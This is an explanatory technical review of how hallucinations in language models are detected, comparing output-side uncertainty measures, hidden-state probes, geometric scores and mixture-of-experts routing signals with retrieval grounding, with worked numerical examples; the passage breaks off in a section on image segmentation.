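# Internal signals of uncertainty in language models, compared with retrieval grounding

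## Hallucination, uncertainty and the two ways of checking an answer

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The same procedure can produce correct answers and invented ones in equally good prose. Researchers call fluent output a hallucination if it is false or if the evidence supplied to the model does not support it. People try to catch hallucinations in two broad ways. One is to measure the model's uncertainty, using either the text it generates or the numbers inside the model. The other is retrieval grounding, which means giving the model relevant sources before it answers or comparing its answer with sources afterwards.

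A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia has given a false answer. If a user asks for an answer based on a passage that mentions only that the Australian parliament met in Melbourne until 1927, "Canberra" is true but unsupported, because the passage doesn't name it. A model might instead answer "Canberra" with a probability of only 0.4, with the rest split between Sydney and Melbourne. That answer is correct and not a hallucination, but a detector that measures uncertainty may well flag it.

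An answer can also be fully supported but false, as "Sydney" would be if the passage wrongly named it as the capital. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "factuality hallucination" for conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for departures from the prompt or the supplied context. Other researchers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic types. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these schemes overlap and that the field has not settled on one.

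*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces models' falsehoods to how they are trained and tested. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model that has not learned a particular birthday in training is left with many plausible dates. From this the paper derives a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after that initial training. Later training often fails to remove the habit, the paper argues, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average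 (0.1 points) than abstaining.

The three birthdays differed from one another, and a detector can use that inconsistency. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word confabulation for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. But a model that has absorbed a common misconception may answer "Sydney" every time, with high probability, when asked for the capital of Australia, so asking again doesn't reveal the error. Such confident errors, wrong answers on which the uncertainty signals are low, are hard to detect with any method that relies on uncertainty.

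### How a model arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector it received. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes this update, apart from a scaling factor, as new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output. For the question mark in "What is the capital of Australia?", the vector at first represents little more than the question mark itself, but after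 many layers it also carries information from "capital" and "Australia".

The model uses its last hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that all values are positive and sum to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one. Most systems pick the token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

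A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with several, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. Despite the name, an expert need not correspond to a subject such as geography. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes an early open model of this type, in which a layer has eight experts, each a standard feed-forward block, and uses two of them for any one token.

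A small component, the router, makes the selection. As *RouterInterp* (2026) sets out the standard design, the router multiplies the token's hidden state by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, applies softmax to turn the scores into weights, and keeps the experts with the highest weights. Only those experts run. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the products:

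layer output = Σ (weight of expert i × output of expert i), over the selected experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, the router gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the layer keeps the top two. Without rescaling, the output is 0.5 times expert one's output plus 0.3 times expert two's. Many models rescale the two remaining weights to sum to one, which gives 0.625 and 0.375. The rescaled weights no longer show how much weight the discarded experts had, which matters to anyone who wants to read uncertainty from the router.

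Real layers are larger. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 48 layers, chooses 8 of 128 experts per layer, so about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the first several layers in that model family assign experts using a fixed formula based only on the token's identity. In those layers, the word "capital" goes to the same experts whatever the question is about, so the assignment can't indicate whether the model has the answer.

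### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can spread probability over several continuations for different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. An example is a model that splits probability between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the question is ambiguous or because several continuations are equally acceptable, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

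Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard mathematical form of the distinction. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probability spreads over the options: zero when one option has all of it, and higher the more options share it. Imagine many models that all fit the training data equally well, and average their predictions. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

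total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement among the models

The average entropy within the models is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the disagreement between them is the epistemic part. Suppose one model gives all its probability to Canberra and another gives all its probability to Sydney. Their averaged prediction is an even split, with an entropy of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Each model alone has an entropy of zero, so the whole 0.69 is epistemic. If both models are asked to name any Australian city, and each puts half its probability on Perth and half on Brisbane, the averaged prediction again has an entropy of 0.69, but all of it is aleatoric because the models agree completely.

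In practice, there is usually only one trained model, with no others to compare it with. Lin and colleagues point out that, for a single model, the formula sets the disagreement to zero and counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from ignorance. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes. The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses, and a single score is not enough to choose between them. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for retrieval or no answer.

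### Signals from the output and signals from inside

Output-side signals use the generated text, the token probabilities or repeated samples. The simplest is token entropy, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example with three candidate tokens, which could stand for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90. It would fall to about 0.4 if one token had 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. Token entropy requires almost no extra computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. At the start of an answer, for example, probability may be divided between "Canberra", "The" and "It" even though all three openings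 lead to the same city.

A system can estimate uncertainty without token probabilities by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. If four of five samples name Canberra and one names Sydney, agreement is 80%. This method works even when the model returns only text, but someone must first decide which answers count as the same.

To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, add up the probabilities within each group, and calculate the entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. Suppose the samples are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney", all weighted equally. Counted as strings, they are five different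 answers with an entropy of 1.61. Grouped by meaning, they form two groups with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.50.

The method can group answers incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples, it put an exact launch date and the year alone of the same launch into separate groups, and so reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the work, recommends about five samples and estimates that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. If all five samples give the same answer, such as "Sydney", the semantic entropy is zero even if that answer is wrong.

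Internal signals come from hidden states, attention or routing. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct. Other methods measure the spread of the hidden states themselves. In MoE models, researchers look at how evenly the router spreads its weight (router entropy) and how similar the outputs of the selected experts are (expert agreement). Many of these signals need only the one run that produces the answer. They require access to the model's internals, which companies that offer their models only through an online interface do not normally give. Terminology varies, and Lin and colleagues class token probabilities with hidden states as "white-box" signals because neither is available from text alone.

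### Grounding before the answer and checking after it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to supply sources beforehand. The system turns the user's question into a search query and runs it against a collection of documents, such as the web, a company's files or a database. It places the best-matching passages in the prompt with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. For the question about Australia, a good search would return a passage that names Canberra, and the model would only have to repeat it.

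*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that RAG does not alter the model's weights; the answer draws on the retrieved sources, and the system can more safely decline when they contain no evidence. However, the model processes a retrieved passage as additional tokens, which influence the answer through attention, alongside what the model learned in training. Nothing in the architecture forces the answer to follow the passage.

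To check a finished answer, the system extracts a claim, searches for relevant sources and compares the claim with them. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%, and the system retrieves a figure of 5.00% and flags the mismatch. Supplying a passage before the model answers can prevent an error that a later check would only find and leave for someone to correct. Checking afterwards also adds a program that judges whether a passage supports a claim, and that program can fail. Both methods depend heavily on the search finding the right passage.

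Farquhar and colleagues withheld passages that contained the answers to some of their test questions, because models given those passages made too few errors to study. This shows how much a good passage can help, but it does not carry over to a search that returns the wrong passages. Uncertainty signals and retrieval can also be combined. In adaptive retrieval, for example, a system searches only when some signal indicates that the model needs it.

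### Scoring a detector

Most studies of uncertainty signals report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

To work out the AUROC by hand, suppose a model answers five questions and gets two wrong. The detector scores the wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and the right answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing every wrong answer with every right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

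On this scale, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning, across 30 combinations of tasks and models. The models date from 2023, so the gap between the two methods is more informative today than either score.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores in the example by ten leaves it at 0.83, but anyone who reads the new scores as probabilities of error will expect fewer than one answer in twenty to be wrong, when two in five are. The new scores are poorly calibrated. In a calibrated detector, about 30% of the answers assigned a 30% chance of error are wrong. A detector can also be calibrated but useless for ranking answers. One that assigns every answer a 40% chance of error is perfectly calibrated on these five questions, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are the same.

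Some uses need only a good ranking of answers, while others also need calibrated scores. An editor who has time to check only ten of a hundred answers needs a good ranking and can ignore the absolute values of the scores. A system that must withhold any answer with more than a 5% chance of error also needs calibrated scores. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, since a developer with enough labelled examples can rescale the scores to match the observed error rates. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the AUROC.

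## The case that hidden states show when an answer is wrong

A language model's hidden states can contain information about its likely errors that its text does not convey. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, tested this on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. They asked the model whether it could answer various queries accurately, and it tended to say yes whether or not it could. They then trained a probe to predict, from the model's hidden state before it had written a word, whether its response would be a hallucination. The probe was right 84% of the time on average across 15 types of task.

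Supporters of this position argue that a model discards much of the information in its hidden states when it writes. A hidden state in a model of this size is a list of about 4,000 numbers, which the model reduces to a single token. If the model writes "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the reader sees only that word, although the hidden states may also contain some information about Canberra. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *INSIDE* that methods which compare finished sentences lose some of the meaning that the hidden states still hold. Benchmarks that reward a guess over "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues criticise, would make the text an even poorer guide to the model's uncertainty.

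This argument does not apply to every error. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) separates false claims that conflict with something the model represents internally from those the model lacks the information to recognise as false. A detector that reads hidden states can, at best, catch only the first kind. If everything a model learned in training named Sydney as the capital of Australia, nothing inside the model would conflict with that answer.

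Researchers use hidden states to detect wrong answers in three main ways. They train a probe on examples of right and wrong answers, compare the hidden states of several sampled answers, or measure the shape and movement of the hidden states in one answer.

### Training a probe

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes SAPLMA, the best-known early probe, which is trained to tell true statements from false ones. The researchers start with labelled statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" (true) and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (false). They run each statement through the language model and save the model's hidden state at a chosen layer. They then train a small neural network to use the saved states to estimate the probability that a statement is true, without changing the language model.

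*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that the network has three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and that Azaria and Mitchell tried it on two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained a separate classifier for each of five layers between the 16th and the last to find where the information was clearest. They also trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so a classifier that had only memorised which cities are capitals would fail when tested on a topic such as animals.

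Success on a new topic does not prove that a probe has learned to detect truth in general. SAPLMA's training statements were all affirmative. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a probe trained this way fails on negated statements, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", while a probe trained on both kinds of statement carries over to other topics. The affirmative-only probe presumably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements, such as whether the city and the country belong together. Adding "not" reverses that correlation.

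A probe of this kind also needs someone to label statements as true or false. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid that by training the probe to predict semantic entropy, the measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For each training question they:

- generate one answer and save a hidden state from it
- sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy
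- mark the question as "high" or "low" entropy, with the cut-off that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible
- fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the mark from the hidden state.

After training, the probe needs only one generated answer, which removes nearly all the extra computation that semantic entropy requires. No step uses correct answers, so the training questions can come from any source.

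Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on five models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-70B, with four question sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), Natural Questions (real search queries) and BioASQ (biomedicine). The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. The AUROC here measures how well they predict variation among answers, which is easier to predict than error. Some of the highest values came from BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe can score well by recognising the type of question.

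For detecting wrong answers, the fairest comparison is between semantic entropy probes and probes trained directly on correctness. The two did about equally well on questions like those in their training data. When Kossen and colleagues trained on three of the question sets and tested on the fourth, the semantic entropy probes scored 8 to 11 AUROC points higher on short answers and 2 to 6 points higher on full sentences. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict from the model's hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on the outside world. Sampling ten answers and computing their semantic entropy still worked better than the semantic entropy probe.

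The probes worked almost as well on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had begun to answer. Ji and colleagues focused on that position. They ran Llama2-7B on more than 700 datasets, from translation to summarisation, and judged its responses with three automatic measures. A response counted as good if it followed logically from the reference or the source and scored above the median on the other two measures, and as a hallucination if it failed on all three. Mixed cases got no label, so the probe's task was easier than it would be in use, where many responses are partly right.

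The probe's accuracy was 74% on dialogue, 77% on translation and 96% on converting numbers. It took 0.05 seconds per query, compared with about 3.4 seconds to write a response, so a system could run it on every query to decide whether to search for sources before answering. But the probe did not transfer well between tasks. When trained on question answering, it was 65% accurate on translation, and when trained on translation, it was 37.5% accurate on question answering, which is worse than random guessing.

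A side experiment in the study weakens the idea that such a probe detects a model's awareness of its own limits. Ji and colleagues fed the same queries to a different model, Mistral-7B, and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict Llama2's errors. On question answering, this probe was right 81% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the probe on Llama2's own states. Because the results are so close, the probe on Llama2's states probably detects mostly how hard a question is for models of this kind, which is still useful for catching errors.

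### Comparing the hidden states of several answers

A detector can also work without training. INSIDE samples several answers to the same question, as semantic entropy does, but compares their hidden states instead of their wording. Chen and colleagues summarize each answer by the hidden state of its last token at a middle layer. For K answers, they then compute a K-by-K covariance matrix, which records how closely each answer's summary varies with every other's.

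The eigenvalues of this matrix show how the variation divides among independent directions. If all the answers have similar hidden states, one direction accounts for nearly everything and the other eigenvalues are close to zero. If the answers have unrelated hidden states, the eigenvalues are of similar size. The score, which Chen and colleagues call the EigenScore, is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues:

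EigenScore = (1/K) × (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K)

Here λ₁ to λ_K are the eigenvalues after the method adds 0.001 to each. Without this addition, identical answers would give eigenvalues of zero, which have no logarithm.

Suppose a model gives the answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and their hidden states are scaled to have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.99 between every pair. The eigenvalues are then about 3, 0.01 and 0.01. Their natural logarithms are 1.10, −4.61 and −4.61, and the score is the average of these, about −2.7. If the answers are instead "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and their hidden states have no covariance, the eigenvalues are all 1 and the score is 0. The eigenvalues add up to about 3 in both cases, but the scores differ because the logarithm turns very small eigenvalues into large negative numbers. In practice, the hidden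 states for three Australian cities would have a good deal of covariance, so the score would fall somewhere in between.

Chen and colleagues tested the EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, with ten answers per question and four question sets. They counted an answer as wrong if it did not closely match the reference answer. For LLaMA-7B, the EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and 0.82 on SQuAD. Measuring how many words the sampled answers share gave 0.75 on both. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer, did slightly better than the EigenScore (0.84 against 0.83). Answers that short vary little in wording, so differences in wording cause few errors in simpler methods, and sampling ten answers gave no advantage. The main comparison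 left out semantic entropy, the closest competing method, so it does not show that hidden states measure agreement in meaning better than a second language model can.

A model that answers "Sydney" every time gets a score near −2.7, the same as one that always answers "Canberra". To reduce such confident errors, Chen and colleagues clipped the top and bottom 0.2% of values in the second-to-last layer while the model generated its answers. They had noticed some extremely large and small values there and suspected that these made the model overconfident. Clipping raised AUROC by at most 1.8 points, so most of the problem remained.

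Papers do not always compute EigenScore the same way. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, averages the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer and by default uses the last available layer. Chen and colleagues had found that averaging works less well than using the last token, and that final layers work much less well than middle ones. EigenScore may therefore perform poorly in a comparison because of the choice of layer and token. The benchmark also uses logarithms to base 10, which would turn a score of −2.7 into about −1.2 but would not change the ranking of answers.

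### Measuring one answer in a single pass

Several newer methods avoid the extra computation of sampling multiple answers by looking for a similar pattern within a single answer, treating the hidden states of its tokens as a cloud of points. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) compares one of them, LLM-Check, with INSIDE. Both use the eigenvalues of a matrix built from hidden states, but INSIDE compares whole answers, while LLM-Check compares the tokens within one.

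LLM-Check, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has two scores that use internal signals. For an answer of m tokens, the hidden score takes the dot product of every pair of token vectors at one layer, arranges the results in an m × m matrix, and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. A high score means the vectors fill a large volume, which the method treats as a sign of hallucination. The attention score averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, and a higher value again counts as a warning.

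Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, examined which errors these scores detect. They wrote questions with numerical answers, such as "What is 46 × 53?", and paired each with the right answer (2438) or an altered one. They then ran Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers as if it had generated them. They could change one property at a time, for example by making the answer wrong, irrelevant or self-contradictory.

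On multiplication, the hidden score separated right answers from badly wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC was 0.69 on the years of historical events, 0.53 (close to chance) on counting words, and 0.57 on all three subjects combined. Scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers within a subject, so a right answer about history could be rated more likely to be wrong than a wrong answer about arithmetic. A chatbot that takes questions on any subject would face this problem constantly. These AUROCs are also the best across all layers, and someone using the method would not know in advance which layer to pick.

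Yeats and colleagues found a way to detect small errors better on their test questions. They replaced the number in the answer with nearby ones (2436, 2437, 2439 and so on), computed the score for each version, and measured how far the original stood out. For the smallest errors, this raised the combined AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96, which shows that the model's states did contain information about whether the answer was wrong. But the method has to locate the exact words to check and generate plausible alternatives, which is easy for a product of two numbers and harder for a sentence about a person's career.

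Their study also found that when a response repeated its answer several times with contradictory numbers, both the hidden score and the attention score were lower than for a correct response, wrongly indicating that it was safer. The hidden score's AUROC on these cases was 0.03, which means that it almost always ranked the contradictory response as safer. It usually ranked irrelevant responses correctly, with an AUROC of 0.94.

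Raimondi and colleagues at the University of Bologna use a simpler count, the D-Score. It also starts from the matrix of token vectors at one layer. It counts the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along its main directions, leaving out those that are too small compared with the largest. For example, if the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 0.5, and only those at least a fifth of the largest count, the D-Score is 3. The researchers expect a false claim to raise the score, reasoning that the model has to represent both the claim and whatever conflicts with it, and that the conflict adds directions.

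The researchers tested the D-Score with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B on FAVA-Annotation and the summaries in RAGTruth. FAVA-Annotation mainly marks factual errors, while RAGTruth marks statements that the supplied source does not support. Again using the best layer for each model, the D-Score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.67 on FAVA-Annotation and between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAGTruth. It beat LLM-Check's hidden score in every case, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.60, given a hallucinated text and a sound one, rates the sound one as more likely to be hallucinated in four out of ten pairs.

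In a further test of the theory behind the D-Score, Raimondi and colleagues asked each model whether the texts in FAVA-Annotation contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated texts that the model had failed to flag. For Llama-3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, on a small set of 118 texts. This rise would be expected if the D-Score works best where the model has information that contradicts the text. It also means that the score was strongest on errors the model could flag when asked.

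*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines two scores based on distances between vectors. The first, dispersion, is the average distance of an answer's token vectors from their centre, or average position, calculated at each layer and then averaged over all layers. For example, three tokens at positions 0, 3 and 6 on a line have their centre at 3 and an average distance of 2. The second score, drift, follows the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token and measures how far their centre moves from each layer to the next. The method scales both scores to a common range and weights them equally.

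Ding and colleagues take low dispersion and low drift as signs of hallucination. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dispersion alone had an AUROC of 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, and drift alone had 0.76. The combined score, D2HScore, varied widely across five models and several tasks. It reached 0.98 for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek on Belebele, a reading test, but the probability of the model's chosen tokens also did well, at 0.92. The gain over token probability was larger on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require scientific theorems. With another distilled model, D2HScore reached 0.76 on those questions, while token probability was at chance. For Llama2-7B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, D2HScore reached only 0.60.

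Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, return to training a probe, but give it a description of how the hidden states change from layer to layer. In each layer's update to a token's vector, attention mostly moves information between tokens that are already in the text, while the feed-forward network mostly adds what the model learned in training. The ICR score estimates which of the two dominates an update, in three steps:

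1. Record how much attention the token pays to each token in the context.
2. Measure how strongly the update points towards the hidden state of each of those tokens.
3. Turn both lists into proportions and compute how much they differ.

If the lists match, the update mostly copies information from the tokens that received attention, and the score is low. A high score suggests that the change came from the feed-forward network. Zhang and colleagues average the score over an answer's tokens to get one number per layer, then train a network with fewer than 16,000 parameters to predict hallucination from those numbers.

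They compared the result with earlier methods on three models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Every method had the same split of training and test questions from each dataset. The AUROC values for Llama-3-8B were:

| Method | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (output-side) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| LLM-Check | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
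| Semantic entropy probe | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ICR Probe | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The trained probes did much better than LLM-Check, which was close to chance on all four sets and did worse than perplexity. Training seems to matter more than the choice of internal quantity. SAPLMA, the oldest of the three probes, beat the ICR Probe on TriviaQA, including on Qwen2.5 (0.82 against 0.77). Probes trained on correctness have an advantage in this table because the training and test questions come from the same dataset, while semantic entropy probes have their main advantage on unfamiliar questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on another, and there too they report the smallest average loss for their own method. Researchers also dispute how much any of these probes adds to a well-chosen output-side signal.

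### Spread across samples, tokens, layers and turns

Papers on these methods often describe the hidden states of a wrong answer as "spread out" or "diffuse", which makes the results sound more alike than they are. INSIDE measures spread across several sampled answers. LLM-Check, the D-Score and the dispersion part of D2HScore measure spread across the tokens of one answer. Drift and the ICR score measure changes across layers. Spread across samples and spread across tokens have no necessary mathematical connection. For example, a model that writes the same long and varied sentence about Sydney five times has almost no spread across samples but may have a great deal across tokens.

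Even detectors that measure the same kind of spread can disagree when the overall size of the hidden-state vectors changes. If every number in an answer's hidden states doubles, the dispersion score also doubles, while LLM-Check's hidden score rises by the logarithm of 4, about 1.39, whatever the answer. The D-Score does not change, because it depends only on the ratio of each singular value to the largest.

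The methods also treat opposite patterns as signs of error. Raimondi and colleagues flag an answer when its tokens spread over many directions, while Ding and colleagues flag it when the tokens lie close together, and both found support for their rule. The tasks may explain this, since the models in the D-Score study read finished texts with factual errors, while those in the D2HScore study worked out answers to problems and test questions. Length may also contribute, as Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long or complex texts can raise the D-Score without any hallucination. They did not include D2HScore in their comparison, so the two rules have not been tested on the same texts. Until they are, anyone who adopts such a score has to check on their own data whether high or low values go with error.

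Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, measure spread over a longer span, across the turns of a conversation. They study AI agents, models that work through a task over many steps and can use tools. At each turn, they record one hidden state, at the last token of the user's message. As the conversation grows, they recalculate the variance of all the states so far, then fit a line to the results. The slope shows whether the states spread out or draw together. If the variance is 1 after two turns, 2 after three and 3 after four, the slope is 1.

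The researchers compared successful and failed attempts at four tasks: mathematics, programming, and customer service for a shop and for an airline. Success means completing the task, which is broader than avoiding false statements. Successful attempts had a higher slope on average in all six combinations of task and model. The difference was largest in mathematics and programming, and was not statistically significant in the airline task for either Qwen3-14B (p = 0.30) or Qwen3-32B (p = 0.057). How well the measure separates success from failure therefore depends on the task. The direction of the difference agrees with Ding and colleagues, who treat a narrow spread as a warning sign.

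Liang and colleagues then used their signals to decide when an agent should switch to slower, step-by-step reasoning. They report that success on the two customer service tasks rose from 24.1% for an agent that never reasons at length to 39.6% when taking the better of two signals in each of four settings. All the signal-driven agents also reasoned at length on the first two turns, and an agent that did only that averaged about 35%, so most of the gain came from this fixed rule. The variance signal averaged about 38%, but it also triggered extra reasoning when the slope was high, although the earlier analysis had linked high slopes to success. Its advantage over the fixed rule is therefore not evidence that the slope identifies turns that are going wrong.

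### Changing the model's internal features

All the results so far are correlations. A probe may predict errors because it reads a state that affects how the model answers, or because it detects that a question is hard. To tell which, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

Kossen and colleagues added a passage to TriviaQA questions that made the answer easy to find. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose from 26% to 78%, and the average semantic entropy of its answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates, which had clustered around a 90% chance of high entropy, also fell, even though it had not been trained on questions with such passages. This suggests that the probe detects more than a question's topic, since the topic stayed the same. The experiment does not show that the model uses the state that the probe reads, because the added passage changes many things inside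 the model at once.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, changed the hidden states directly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that respond to names the model can recall facts about and others that respond to names it does not recognise. When they strengthened an "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer questions about people and films it had facts about. Strengthening a "known" feature made the model invent details about unfamiliar names when it would otherwise have declined to answer. They found the features in the model before it was trained as a chat assistant, but the same features still controlled refusals afterwards. This suggests that the later training used a distinction the model already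 had.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but says that it can't tell which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

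These interventions are the best evidence that a model's internal state can help cause an error, since changing it turned a refusal into a hallucination. They also show that the mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, so it can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that some hallucinations arise this way, because the familiar name suppresses the refusal and the model then has to produce an answer. "Australia" is a very familiar name, so this mechanism would not stop a model from answering "Sydney" when asked for the country's capital.

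## The case that expert routing and agreement show uncertainty

Mixture-of-experts models offer internal signals that other transformers lack, from the router's weights and from the outputs of the experts it selects. Researchers who use these signals compare the experts to an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that answer the same question. When the models in an ensemble disagree, it is a sign that they lack knowledge. By analogy, a mixture-of-experts model may lack knowledge when its router spreads weight evenly over the experts, or when the selected experts produce very different outputs.

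Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, built a detector called InnerExpert on this idea. They know of no earlier method that used routing signals to detect hallucinations in text, so most of the direct evidence comes from their experiments.

### Disagreement as a measure of missing knowledge

The analogy relies on the split of total entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. For M models with predictions p₁ to p_M and an average prediction p, the split is:

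H(p) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ KL(p_m ‖ p)

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one model's prediction is from the average and is zero when the two are the same.

Suppose one model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, and a second model gives the reverse. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. Each model alone has an entropy of about 0.33, so the remaining 0.37 is epistemic. Each model's divergence from the average is also 0.37: 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

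Fonseca and colleagues argue that a hallucination is likely when epistemic uncertainty is large compared with aleatoric uncertainty and the model still answers confidently. They acknowledge that the mathematical link between disagreement and error does not hold for language models. Because they have only one model to measure, they use routing signals in place of disagreement, and cite a study of image recognition as evidence that this works.

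### Evidence from image segmentation

In that study, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, worked with networks that label every pixel of a traffic scene, for example as road or tree. They trained one network on highway scenes and another on urban scenes, then froze both and trained a gate, which does the job of a router, to weight their predictions for each image. The combined prediction is a weighted average:

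p(class) = w_highway × p_highway(class) + w_urban × p_urban(class)

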